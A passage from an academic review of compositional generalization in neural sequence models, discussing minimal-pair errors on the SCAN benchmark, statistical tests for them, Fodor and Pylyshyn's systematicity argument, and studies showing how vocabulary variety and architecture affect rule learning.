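Dessì and Baroni left out significance tests, as was common at the time. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2017 papers from two leading venues and found that researchers often ignored or misused such tests.

McNemar's test is the standard one for paired results that are either right or wrong. Researchers in language processing mostly use it to compare two algorithms on the same test items. To use it for minimal pairs, one puts two verbs in place of the two algorithms and frames in place of the items. Each frame then falls into one of four cells:

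| | "Run" command correct | "Run" command wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Walk" command correct | n₁₁ | n₁₂ |
| "Walk" command wrong | n₂₁ | n₂₂ |

The test ignores the frames where both commands succeed or both fail. If the two verbs are equally hard for the network, each split pair is like a coin toss, and n₁₂ and n₂₁ should be about equal. The test statistic is

z = (n₁₂ − n₂₁) / √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)

and values beyond about ±2 are unlikely if the verbs are equally hard. For example, suppose that 750 of the 1,764 frames in the jump split give different results for "walk" and "run". If they divide evenly, 375 to 375, z is 0. If they divide 420 to 330, z is 3.29, with a probability of about 0.001 under equal difficulty.

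McNemar's test thus measures whether one verb is harder than the other, not whether more pairs split than one would expect. In the nine-command example, each pair of verbs splits once in each direction, so z is 0 in every comparison even though two thirds of the pairs split. A non-significant result would mean only that neither verb is harder for the network overall.

Different versions of the test can disagree. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give an example with 161 cancer patients, of whom 16 had a complete response only after an additional treatment and 6 only before it. The formula above gives p = 0.033, while the exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, gives 0.053. They recommend a compromise called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.035 here. They calculated its false-alarm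 rate exactly for 9,595 settings, and it never exceeded the nominal 5%. The choice of version matters little with 750 split pairs, but it could matter for a subset such as the frames with "around left thrice".

A permutation test is more flexible because the researcher can choose what to measure and what to shuffle. The researcher calculates a statistic from the real results, then many times over shuffles the results in a way that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis under test is true and recalculates the statistic. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as extreme as the real one. Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2022), in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*, note that researchers normally draw shuffles at random because there are too many possible shuffles to list. Their exact algorithm, which works for certain statistics, was ten times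 faster than 20,000 random shuffles on a common dataset.

For SCAN, three kinds of shuffle are useful:

- Shuffling the errors over all test commands shows how uneven an error profile would be by chance. With 2,373 errors among the 7,706 commands, the error share of "walk" would typically deviate from 31% by about one point. A share of 40% for "around" would be far outside the range. So the network lacking "around left" and "opposite right" would fail this test easily, even if its profile looked flat in a plot.
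- Shuffling the results among the verbs within each frame tests for differences between verbs. Frames can be as easy or as hard as they like, since every result stays in its frame. This is the same question as in McNemar's test, but it can cover three or four verbs at once. (Cochran's Q test, an extension of McNemar's, does so too.)
- Shuffling each verb's results over the frames tests whether frames matter. If some frames are hard for every verb, the verbs fail together and the real results contain fewer split pairs than the shuffled ones.

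The nine-command example is small enough to do the last of these by hand. Each verb fails in one of three frames, so there are 27 possible arrangements. They contain four split pairs on average, while the example contains six. Six of the 27 arrangements have that many, so p = 0.22. This is too little evidence to detect the rule, but the same pattern repeated over hundreds of frames would show it clearly.

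All these tests treat commands or frames as independent, but in SCAN they are not. "Jump left after walk" and "jump left after walk twice" share most of their words, and a network that fails one probably tends to fail the other. Dror and colleagues point out that most language datasets have this problem and that it is hard to quantify. Dependence usually makes p-values too small. One partial remedy is to group all frames that contain the same phrase with "jump" and shuffle each group as a block. Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effects of words and frames jointly.

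### A better experiment

Modest changes to the original experiment would be enough to answer most of these questions, because the most demanding part, training the networks, would stay the same.

1. Choose words that are interchangeable in the training set as well as in the language, so that swapping them throughout leaves the training set unchanged. In the jump split these are "walk", "look" and "run", and "left" and "right" also qualify if one swaps the turns along with them. "Twice" and "thrice" do not, although Keysers and colleagues treat them as equivalent when they group commands into patterns.

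2. Enumerate every frame instead of picking examples from the errors. The jump split has 1,764 frames for the three verbs. The around-right split has 2,055 for all four verbs, which give 12,330 pairs. Many commands there contain two verbs and so belong to two frames, which is one more reason not to treat the pairs as independent.

3. For each network separately, record which pairs split and in which direction, and store the outputs. A pair in which the network drops the jump for "run" and a pair in which it makes a wrong turn may have different causes. At this stage one should also compare the probabilities of the wrong and correct outputs, as Lake and Baroni did, to exclude search failures.

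4. Calculate error shares for single words and for pairs and triples of words, and compare them with shuffled errors. Include the position of each word, because "walk" before "after" might behave differently from "walk" following it.

5. Test for differences between verbs with McNemar's test or by shuffling within frames, and for differences between frames by shuffling across them. Report the number of split pairs whatever the tests show, since McNemar's test can't detect an excess of them.

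6. Repeat this with at least ten seeds, and draw a new sample of training commands each time. Five seeds are too few for conclusions about individual pairs. If errors were independent and equally common in all networks, a given pair would split in a given direction in 21% of networks. Among 5,292 pairs, about five would then split the same way in all five networks by pure chance. With ten networks the expected number is about 0.002. To find out whether the starting values or the training sample caused a split, one can hold one of them fixed and vary the other.

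7. Try to predict the errors. For each network, fit a statistical model to the results on half of the frames, using the words and their combinations, and see how well it predicts the other half. For a fair test, all commands that share a phrase with "jump" should go into the same half. If the model does no better than the overall error rate, the errors are unsystematic as far as that model can tell. If it does better, its strongest predictors show which combinations to examine next, including any that the language itself treats as equivalent.

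## First view: the network has learned no rules

If the words in a command do not predict whether the network will get it right, a simple explanation is that the network has no composition rules. In that case, it reached 69.2% on the jump split some other way, perhaps by treating new commands like the training commands they most resemble. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave reasons to expect such failures three decades before anyone found them in SCAN. Baroni, who helped find them, agrees that the network lacks systematic rules but takes a much more favourable view of networks that work without them.

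### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn started from the observation that no native English speaker can say that John loves the girl without also being able to say that the girl loves John. This would be surprising if people learned their language by memorizing a phrase book. A tourist can memorize the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

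Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that sentences consist of parts, and that speakers have rules that apply to every part of the right kind. "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, so a rule for joining two noun phrases with "loves" produces both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". The words must also mean roughly the same thing in both sentences. Knowing the words is little help with an idiom like "kick the bucket", where they lose their usual meanings. Fodor and Pylyshyn applied the same argument to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so thoughts must have parts too.

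They saw no such parts in the networks of their time. A network's response to an input depends on the strengths of its connections, which depend on the statistics of its training. Nothing in the design prevents a network from having the right connections for one input but not for a closely related one.

They accepted that a network could be systematic if it were built to carry out a system of rules. But the rules would then explain its behaviour, and the network would only be the machinery that runs them. So they argued only that networks can have gaps, not that they will.

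The SCAN pairs are gaps of this kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for gaps in vocabulary, since someone can know "cat" and not "conifer", but the network had seen "walk" and "run" in the same contexts. In the first pair, the network produced a jump for "jump" in the command with "walk" but nothing for it in the command with "run". This could not happen if the network had a rule for "after" and always followed it.

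### Whether a failure shows that a rule is missing

Concluding that the network has no such rule is a further step. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, objects to such steps. It argues that failure on one task rarely rules out an ability we otherwise have good reason to attribute, provided something else explains the failure better. The objection relies on Chomsky's distinction between competence, the knowledge a system has, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) criticizes researchers for often treating bad performance as proof of missing competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer a test question in the required format, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the relevant competence.

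Fodor and Pylyshyn used the same distinction to excuse human errors. "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" is a grammatical sentence that hardly anyone can follow. They attributed the difficulty to limited memory and pointed out that people often do better with more time or pencil and paper. This suggests a way to test the excuse, since errors of performance should become more common as a task demands more memory or attention, and less common when the system has more of either.

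The minimal pairs fit this pattern badly. Both commands require the same operations, so neither should be more demanding. It is also unclear what more time would mean for this network. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that the human distinction between competence and performance does not apply to current language models, because there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change their behaviour on hard sentences. That is doubtful for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, but it fits the SCAN network better, since that network does a fixed amount of computation for each action it outputs. A person who makes a slip also usually gets it right the next time, whereas a trained network whose weights no longer change will normally repeat the same wrong answer.

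But *Deflating Deflationism* also lists interference between a model's internal mechanisms, besides memory and attention, as something that can get in the way of a rule. Perhaps the SCAN network had a process that put the jump in the right place, and the vector for "run" disrupted it. The vectors for "walk" and "run" started from different random numbers, so "run" could disrupt the process every time even if "walk" did not.

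The pairs are therefore strong evidence against one excuse for the errors, but interference remains possible. Deciding between interference and a missing rule would require looking inside the network, and Dessì and Baroni report no such analysis. The behaviour does establish that any rule the network had for "after" did not reliably control its output.

### Generalizing without rules

In his review discussing these errors, Baroni separates two abilities that linguists usually treat together. Productivity is the ability to handle new expressions, while systematic composition means applying a rule in the same way to everything of the right type. Productivity doesn't require rules. People seem to decide whether an unfamiliar object belongs to a category partly by how much it resembles members they know, and this process is probably too fuzzy for strict rules to capture. Baroni also mentions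 the linguist Charles Hockett's conjecture that speakers at an early stage of human language made new expressions by blending whole ones in inconsistent ways.

On this account, the SCAN network is productive, because it executes most new commands correctly, but it is not systematic. Baroni found a parallel in an experiment by Jacob Andreas, who trained pairs of networks to describe objects to each other in codes of their own. Some of the less compositional codes worked as well for new objects as the more compositional ones.

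This could also explain the minimal pairs. If a network handles a new command by its resemblance to familiar ones, success depends on where the command falls among the network's internal vectors. "Walk" and "run" have different vectors, so one command might fall close enough to the right examples to succeed while the other falls slightly too far away. Baroni does not develop this explanation, and nobody has shown that it happened in these two pairs.

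The same review contains evidence against the view that networks learn no rules. Gulordava and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, then tested it on nonsense sentences that differed only in whether the verb was singular or plural. It preferred the grammatical version in 74% of the English cases, where guessing would give 50%. In Italian it scored 85.5%, against 88.4% for people. Lakretz and colleagues then examined the network's internal units and found that very few carried information about singular and plural over long distances. These number units had strong connections to others that responded to sentence structure. When the researchers set the number units to zero, performance fell towards chance.

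Baroni accepts that this network developed genuine grammatical mechanisms. He claims only that the networks lack systematic composition rules, which is a narrower claim than the name of this view suggests. Gulordava's network also made many errors, which matters for the objection above. Someone who saw only those errors might have concluded, as some researchers did, that the network relied on shallow tricks. The SCAN network differs in design and training, so it may not contain similar mechanisms, but its errors alone can't show that it lacks them.

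Baroni also argues that natural language is only partly systematic. An English speaker who meets the invented verb "spling" may well form the past tense "splung" because the verb sounds like "cling" and "fling", and other speakers can recognize the pattern. Baroni lists similar phenomena in word formation and syntax, and thinks that networks might help to explain them. This is a good reason to study networks that generalize by resemblance, but it doesn't excuse the errors in SCAN. SCAN has no irregular verbs, every word in it is an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in it links "run" to a missing jump.

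### Errors that nobody knows how to correct

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) distinguish systematic errors, in which a model consistently applies a wrong assumption, from unsystematic ones, which they describe as erratic "glitches". A model that makes systematic errors might have learned the correct rules if it had started from the right assumptions. Unsystematic errors are worse in their view, because people may not understand what causes them and so may not know how to correct them.

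In SCAN, a network might treat "around" as always involving left turns. It would then turn left in every "around right" command and score 0% on the around-right split, far below the 56.7% that Dessì and Baroni's network reached. But that one mistake would explain all its errors, and anyone could find it by reading a few of them. By this standard, the lower-scoring network would be closer to having the rules.

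Woydt and colleagues wrote about networks that learn how to learn, and they reported unsystematic errors in Lake and Baroni's MLC network too. Their distinction applies more widely, but it partly depends on what people know. The nine-command example in the previous section looked unsystematic until one knew the rule behind it. An error that nobody can explain today may follow from a wrong assumption that nobody has thought of yet.

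Researchers can sometimes reduce errors without understanding them. When Lake and Baroni added 32 composed "jump" commands to training, their network got most of the others right, although they had not diagnosed the individual failures. But when errors are unsystematic, researchers can't tell in advance which commands will still fail. For this reason, Woydt and colleagues ask for either direct inspection of a network's representations or much more thorough tests of its behaviour before anyone credits it with systematic skills.

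### Synonyms and new combinations

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues ran tests of this more thorough kind. They created a language of string-editing instructions with ten functions. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C, and "echo A B C" gives A B C C. Functions can also apply to the results of other functions. They trained an LSTM with attention, a transformer and a convolutional network of the type Dessì and Baroni used, three times each, on about 85,000 examples.

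The recombination test used four pairs of functions, such as "swap repeat", that were absent from the training set, though each function still appeared there in other combinations. The substitution test gave four functions a second name and checked whether the network's output stayed the same when one name replaced the other. This measures consistency separately from accuracy, because two identical wrong answers count as consistent.

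| Test | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test examples: correct | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| New pairs of functions: correct | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Both names equally common: same output | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Second name rare: same output | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Second name rare, at least one answer wrong: same output | 14% | 9% | 34% |

Every network did much worse on new pairs of functions, although it answered most ordinary examples correctly. The convolutional network's accuracy also varied by pair, from 46% for "append remove_second" to 67% for "repeat remove_second".

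The last row seems to support the first view most strongly. A network with a wrong rule should apply it under either name and make the same mistake twice, but the convolutional network did so in only 9% of the cases with an error. Goodale and Mascarenhas make the related point that it shouldn't matter to a language user whether "sofa" or "chesterfield", an older Canadian word for the same thing, carries the meaning. In this test, however, the second name appeared in only 0.1% of the training examples, and only in examples with no other function. Many of the mismatches may therefore mean only that the network had not learned the new name, as Hupkes and colleagues recognize.

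"Walk" and "run" are more like the names that were equally common, and for those the convolutional network gave the same output 95% of the time. This suggests that its errors were mostly consistent, though Hupkes and colleagues do not spell this out. The network got about 15% of ordinary examples wrong. If it did about as well in this experiment, at least two thirds of its wrong answers stayed exactly the same when the name changed, because only 5% of all answers changed.

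But synonyms make consistency easy, since a network can give both names nearly the same vector. The convolutional network did roughly this, with an average cosine distance of 0.14 between a function and its synonym, compared with 0.85 between different functions. It could not do the same with "walk" and "run" in SCAN, because they stand for different actions. A composition rule lets a network combine both words with others in the same way while keeping their meanings distinct, which is harder than giving synonyms similar vectors.

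Hupkes and colleagues also made the networks work step by step, feeding the result of each function back in as input to the next. The convolutional network's final answer differed from its direct answer 41% of the time. In training, functions had applied to strings of at most five letters, and the most common mistakes involved longer strings. The LSTM failed completely on these, while the convolutional network still got some right at 12 or 13 letters. They suggest that the convolutional network's gradual decline may reflect performance more than competence.

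One experiment by Hupkes and colleagues suggests that the networks did learn rules. They changed the correct output for four pairs of functions, so that "echo remove_first A , B C" gave A B C instead of B C C, and put a small number of these exceptions into the training set. At their peak during training, the networks gave the regular answer to 68% (LSTM), 79% (convolutional network) and 88% (transformer) of the exceptions, although the training examples contradicted it. Hupkes and colleagues take this as a clear sign that the networks had captured the rule at that point. The result rules out pure memorization, but a network that generalized by resemblance might make the same mistake, because the exceptions look just like a much larger number of regular examples.

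### Nonsense words

Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, start from Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that words keep their meaning from one sentence to the next. They trained networks to identify which of seven logical relations holds between two sentences. A person can tell that "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug" contradict each other without knowing what "blicket" or "wug" means, because the contradiction depends only on the meanings of "all", "some" and "don't".

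The artificial language combined a fixed set of such words with separate blocks of six nouns and six verbs. The smaller training set had 20 blocks and 51,743 sentence pairs, and the larger had 185 blocks and 478,649 pairs. For the main tests, Goodwin and colleagues used 20 further blocks of new nouns and verbs, represented by random vectors that the networks had never trained on. All blocks had the same structure, so a network that gave "all" and "some" fixed meanings should have done equally well on each. The SCAN pairs make the same kind of comparison, but between single verbs rather than whole sets of words.

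The first column of the table gives accuracy in per cent for all relations, and the other columns give it only for pairs of sentences that contradict each other. Standard deviations across blocks are in brackets. The reversal test gave the network pairs it had already correctly classified as contradictions, with the two sentences in the opposite order.

| Network | Familiar words, small set | New words, small set | New words, large set | Reversal, small set | Reversal, large set |
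|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 95.1 (0.2) | 55.7 (20.3) | 84.2 (12.3) | 63.0 (36.2) | 70.5 (33.7) |
| Convolutional | 95.4 (0.1) | 73.3 (10.8) | 73.7 (18.3) | 63.4 (35.9) | 77.8 (26.0) |
| LSTM with attention | 93.1 (0.9) | 23.7 (11.5) | 80.0 (16.6) | 66.9 (31.5) | 84.3 (23.9) |
| LSTM with pooling | 96.0 (0.5) | 90.7 (11.0) | 85.5 (14.1) | 57.2 (38.2) | 65.6 (35.1) |

Accuracy hardly varied between blocks with familiar words, but in the reversal test it had a mean of 63% and a standard deviation of 36 points. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the network must have done very badly with some sets of nonsense words. Goodwin and colleagues found no sign that the networks did better with new words whose vectors were close to those of trained words, so unusual vectors don't easily explain the variation.

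A third test replaced one familiar word with another, for example "all" with "some", in a pair that the network had classified correctly. Here too, results depended on the nonsense words around the replacement, and also on which sentence of the pair was changed. In one type of replacement, the LSTM with attention was right every time when the change was in the first sentence, but only 86.6% of the time when it was in the second. A correct answer before the change is weaker evidence than Goodwin and colleagues take it to be. They reason that it proves the network had given the nonsense words suitable meanings, but a network choosing among seven relations will sometimes be right by luck or by a shortcut. In those cases, a later error is little evidence of how the network interprets "some".

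The networks also did worst on contradictions. In the reversal test, they scored at least 87% on every other relation, and 100% when the two sentences were equivalent. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that word meanings in the networks vary with context, and their results support this well. But networks with this kind of variation could still have fairly dependable rules for some relations and poor ones for others.

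The larger training set raised the LSTM with attention from 23.7% to 80.0% on contradictions with new words. Much of that network's failure therefore came from the examples it was originally trained on. The convolutional network barely changed, and the LSTM with pooling got slightly worse.

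## Second view: the training data hid an ability to learn rules

The jump split's training data has only three verbs in longer commands. Perhaps ordinary networks can learn SCAN's rules, but three verbs are too few for them to learn that the rules apply to verbs in general. If so, a richer training set should raise the scores without any change to the network or the test.

### Adding verbs without adding data

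Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, tried this by adding new verbs to SCAN. Each was a random word, such as "swim" or "clap", that had its own action and followed the same rules as "walk". To keep the training set from growing, they removed original commands and divided the set equally among the verbs. With 100 verbs, each appears in about 130 commands, whereas "walk" appears in 5,943 in the original. "Jump" appeared once, alone, without the extra copies that Lake and Baroni had included. The 7,706 test commands stayed the same.

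Accuracy on the jump test rose with the number of verbs in the training data, for both transformers and LSTMs, and approached 100%. With enough verbs, a transformer did well even when trained on 2,000 commands, less than a fifth of the original number. More verbs also helped when the single example of "jump" was a longer command such as "jump twice". In that case, networks trained with the original three verbs scored near zero, while those trained with 100 verbs were nearly perfect.

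Patel and colleagues show most of these accuracies only in graphs. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) report numerical accuracies for transformers in a similar experiment in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*. Their training sets grew along with the vocabulary, but every network trained for the same number of steps. The table shows means over five runs, with the spread in brackets.

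| Basic words in training | Jump | Around-right |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 3.5% (1.7) | 19.9% (10.4) |
| 2 times as many | 77.4% (17.7) | 73.0% (20.1) |
| 20 times | 99.7% (0.3) | 99.4% (0.7) |
| 200 times | 99.9% (0.04) | 99.0% (1.0) |

To separate the effect of word variety from that of dataset size, they cut the 20-fold set for around-right to the size of the doubled one. Accuracy was still 96.1%, so most of the gain over 73.0% came from the variety of words.

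### How the extra verbs might help

Patel and colleagues looked at the embeddings, the vectors that a network learns for individual words. As they added verbs to the training data, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs by three measures of distance. The rest of the network computes its output from these vectors, so it is likely to treat words with similar vectors alike. Zhou and colleagues found the same movement along the direction in which the embeddings varied most. After training on the original set, "jump" was at −0.84 and the other three verbs were between 0.02 and 0.75. With 20 times as many words, all four were between 0.41 and 0.75.

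This is a correlation, and Patel and colleagues present it only as a possible reason for the improvement. They do not explain why the embedding moves. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a varied training set favours learning the rules over memorizing the answer to each command, because each new command makes memorization harder while the rules remain about as hard to learn.

They tested this on GeoQuery, a set of English questions about geography, by making memorization easier. In one training schedule, they trained the network on only a fifth of the examples for the first fifth of training, then gradually added the rest. Accuracy on one split fell from 42.4% to 24.8%. When the early examples covered only a fifth of the basic words, it fell to 1.7%.

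A fine-tuning experiment by Patel and colleagues gives better evidence that a network can hold rules separately from the words they apply to. They first trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 commands each, then continued training it on the original SCAN jump set. The transformer did very poorly on the jump test when this second stage updated the whole network, but was nearly perfect when it updated only the embeddings and the output layer.

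In the second case, the frozen layers must have contained something that worked for any verb with a suitable embedding, including a verb seen only once. The other network started with the same layers but lost this ability while training on the same commands. A network can fit those commands without treating "jump" as a verb, so training did not favor keeping the ability. A poor score on the jump split is therefore weak evidence about what a design can learn, or even about what a particular network could once do. But the researchers knew which layers to freeze, and networks are ordinarily trained without that knowledge.

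In another experiment, Patel and colleagues kept the original three verbs but changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK in both training and testing. A transformer then scored almost 100%, although it had seen the word "jump" only once. The difficulty therefore seems to be producing JUMP in positions where the network has never produced it. This fits Lake and Baroni's good results for "turn left", whose action was already familiar. It may also be related to the missing JUMP in the output for "jump left after run".

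### When it fails

An added verb helps only if the network sees it in enough commands. Patel and colleagues built a very uneven training set in which 10% of the verbs appeared in 500 longer commands each, 30% in ten, and the rest in one. Transformers struggled to generalize from it. Milder unevenness did not hurt generalization, and networks performed well even with fewer verbs.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found something similar in simple feedforward networks. Each task combined a few modules from a fixed set. The networks performed well when a few modules were especially common but noticeably worse when a few were rare.

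The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger networks do better. In Patel and colleagues' experiments, larger transformers did worse on the jump test, although every size was nearly perfect on the random split. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks consistently did better, provided they had enough training tasks. These results are compatible if larger networks use their extra capacity to memorize whenever the data make that possible. Consistent with this, Patel and colleagues' larger models did less badly as the number of verbs grew.

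*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes mixed results from Qiu and colleagues on whether larger pretrained language models handle new combinations better. When fine-tuned, larger models did no better than smaller ones or even did worse. When given examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

### Variety in rules as well as words

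Extra verbs show a network that its rules apply to many words, but they leave open whether it could learn a new rule equally well. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) studied both kinds of learning in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They made 120 versions of the SCAN training set, nearly all of similar size, and trained transformers with 14 seeds on each. Some versions had up to 90 extra verbs, and others had up to 90 extra modifiers, such as "avaa", where "walk avaa left" means LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN.

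They held out "opposite" much as they had "jump", leaving one example in training, "walk opposite right". The networks got about 0–3% of the new "opposite" commands right when training included few other modifiers, and between 60% and 90% when it included many. Adding verbs had a similar effect on "jump", so a transformer can learn a rule from one example if it has seen enough similar rules.

Adding variety to one part of the language could also lower accuracy on another. With 90 extra verbs and no extra modifiers, accuracy on "jump" was 93%. Adding 90 modifiers lowered it to 76%, probably because each verb then had fewer examples in a training set of fixed size.

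Moisio and colleagues found a similar effect in COGS, which pairs English sentences with logical formulas. In training, phrases like "a cat on a mat" occur only as objects, and the test uses them as subjects. Accuracy rose from 1.7% to 73.3% as they added adjectives, relative clauses, plurals and other natural variety to the training data, and to 92.4% with two invented constructions. Enlarging the original training set by 60% with sentences of the same kinds made no difference.

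The position of the new phrases also mattered. Phrases like "a man painting a spaceship" raised accuracy to 32.0% when they occurred as both subjects and objects, but only to 0.2% when they occurred as subjects alone. Apparently, the two kinds of phrase had to appear in the same position during training before the network would treat them alike. "Jump" poses a similar problem, since it shares only the one-word command with the other verbs.

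Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the combinations in training and test become more different. The 2026 experiments complicate that account, because adding variety to the training set made it less like the test set by the same measure, yet accuracy rose.

Work outside SCAN also supports this view. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to recognize two features of an image, such as colour and shape. Even with four times as many images of the same combinations, the networks' accuracy still dropped by 60–80% on new combinations. This result is less informative because each colour occurred with only one shape, so no learner could have told from the images which label referred to which feature. The paper also reports a more useful result, that networks trained on more than three quarters of all combinations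 exceeded 90% accuracy on the rest in most datasets.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a robot that carried out 85.1% of unfamiliar commands when trained with a 17-word vocabulary, but only 29% with an 11-word vocabulary. Training always used a third of the commands, so the smaller vocabulary also meant fewer training examples.

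### What it means for a network to have a rule

The model's architecture also affects accuracy. Chaabouni and colleagues kept SCAN unchanged and gave the transformer two features of the convolutional network: a gate that multiplies the output of each attention layer by a learned number between 0 and 1, and some form of preference for nearby words. The table gives mean accuracy for the best settings of each version.

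| Network | Jump | Around-right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 3.4% | 97.6% |
| With gate | 17.2% | 85.2% |
| With gate, and convolutions instead of self-attention | 25.7% | 38.4% |
| With gate and a fixed limit on attention distance | 33.6% | 97.6% |
| With gate and learned weights for each distance | 43.0% | 92.6% |
| Dessì and Baroni's convolutional network | 69.2% | 56.7% |

Changing the attention without adding the gate did not help in preliminary tests. The results come from only three seeds, and the 43.0% figure has a standard error of 9.5 points, so the ranking of the gated versions is uncertain. But the plain transformer is far better than the convolutional network on around-right and far worse on jump, and these differences are too large to be noise.

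The around-right result suggests that the plain transformer learns the rule for "around", since it applies "around" to a direction it had never seen with that word. Yet the same design fails nearly every longer command with "jump", including most or all of those with "around". The two scores come from separate networks trained on different commands, so they do not show one network applying the rule inconsistently. But the network in the jump split had plenty of evidence about "around", having seen it with both directions and three verbs. It more likely failed because it did not treat "jump" as a word to which the rule applies.

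So a network can apply a rule reliably to the words it has grouped together and still fail on a word outside the group. A claim that it has the rule needs to specify which words the rule covers. The overall score on a split doesn't separate whether the network has the rule from which words it applies the rule to, and which of two designs scores higher can change from one split to the next.

The answer also depends on the settings. On around-right, Zhou and colleagues' plain transformer scored 19.9%, while Chaabouni and colleagues' scored 97.6%. Chaabouni and colleagues chose the settings with the best test results, whereas Zhou and colleagues chose models by their accuracy on development data. The higher score shows that a transformer can learn to combine "around" and "right" from the original training set, but evidently it often doesn't.

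### Should a rule learner need dozens of verbs?

Someone who thinks these networks lack rules can reply that a learner of rules should not need so many verbs, because three others are plenty if it has the rule for "twice" and knows that "jump" is a verb. Patel and colleagues partly concede this, since they claim only that standard networks have "some" tendency to generalize this way, weaker than that of networks designed to do so.

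Such designs do much better on the original verbs. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that processes word order and word meaning separately. With two longer "jump" commands in its training data, it got 99.997% of the others right, whereas Lake and Baroni's LSTM stayed below 39% with eight such commands. In *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021), most tested variants of an LSTM with an added component for translating single words reached 99% on the jump split in at least one run.

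One can also help an ordinary transformer use what the original data contain. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) automatically extracted recurring templates such as "_ around _ twice" from the training commands and replaced the words in the gaps with numbered placeholders. Their transformer reached 47.8% on jump and about 20% on around-right. When trained on 39% of the data, it still scored 40.7% on jump.

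An experiment by Zhou and colleagues also supports the reply, though they didn't design it for that purpose. They copied SCAN's entire vocabulary many times and rewrote the training set in the copied words. This requires no knowledge of which words are verbs, and the rewritten commands contain no new facts about the language. Yet accuracy on around-right rose from 19.9% to 95.5%. The network could therefore in principle have learned the rules from the evidence in the original training set, but that set was too small to make it do so.

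Uselis and colleagues show a similar contrast for images. They prove that if a network represents each image as a sum of one vector per feature, it can learn to recognize every combination of feature values from just two combinations for each value. But the networks they trained developed such representations only when they had seen most of the combinations.

It is still debatable how much a model should be expected to learn from three verbs. Bastings and colleagues' objection that nothing in training identifies "jump" as a verb is partly convincing here. Three verbs that work both alone and in longer commands are weak evidence that every one-word command works this way, much weaker than 100 would be. A cautious learner of rules might also need more cases before generalizing. In 2019, Geiger and colleagues proposed a stricter position, that a test is fair only if the training set shows each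 operation with every form of input it will be tested on. Moisio and colleagues reject this position because people easily understand sentence structures they have never encountered.

People also generalize from few words in artificial languages. Patel and colleagues cite experiments with a task called Colors, which has only 14 training examples and three words used in combinations. People can do the task, but standard networks score near zero. However, people bring a lifetime of language to it, including thousands of verbs. For the same reason, MLC first gives a network practice on many small languages. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, found that networks do better when the training data are spread more evenly over the parts of the language, as measured by entropy. They propose success at low entropy, where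 the data help least, as the target for future models.

### The errors that remain

None of this explains the minimal pairs very well. A badly placed embedding for "jump" could make the network unreliable on all commands with the word, but both commands in the first pair use the same embedding, and the second pair doesn't contain "jump". Patel and colleagues tested only transformers and LSTMs, so it is unclear how much extra verbs would have helped the convolutional network.

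In Zhou and colleagues' results, accuracy on jump differed little between seeds when it was near 0% or 100%, but the spread was 17.7 points when accuracy was 77.4%. Dessì and Baroni's network, at 69.2%, was also in this middle range. Perhaps its training set was just varied enough for a network of its design to start learning general rules, and how far each run got and which commands benefited depended on chance. Split pairs would then be a sign of incomplete learning. Testing this would require results for individual commands at each level of variety.

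Higher accuracy could make errors rarer without making them more systematic. If every command is equally likely to fail, independently of the others, the chance that a given partner of a failed command succeeds equals the accuracy. That partner would succeed for about 69% of errors at 69.2% accuracy, and for nearly all of them at 99.7%.

Errors can also be highly systematic. Moisio and colleagues' transformers scored close to 100% on a group of simple English questions, and the few remaining errors had a common source. They involved questions like "Who froze?" and "What rolled?", in which the subject undergoes the event. In training, these verbs had mostly occurred with an object, as in "a cat freezes the atmosphere", where the subject causes the event. A network that applied the common pattern too broadly would make exactly these mistakes.

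For SCAN, Patel and colleagues ran an experiment that could have answered the question. They trained a transformer on 100 verbs in normal use and ten more that each appeared only once, alone. They then put each of the ten into all 7,706 frames from the jump test, making 77,060 commands. The ten verbs were interchangeable both in training and in the language, so every frame provides 45 minimal pairs.

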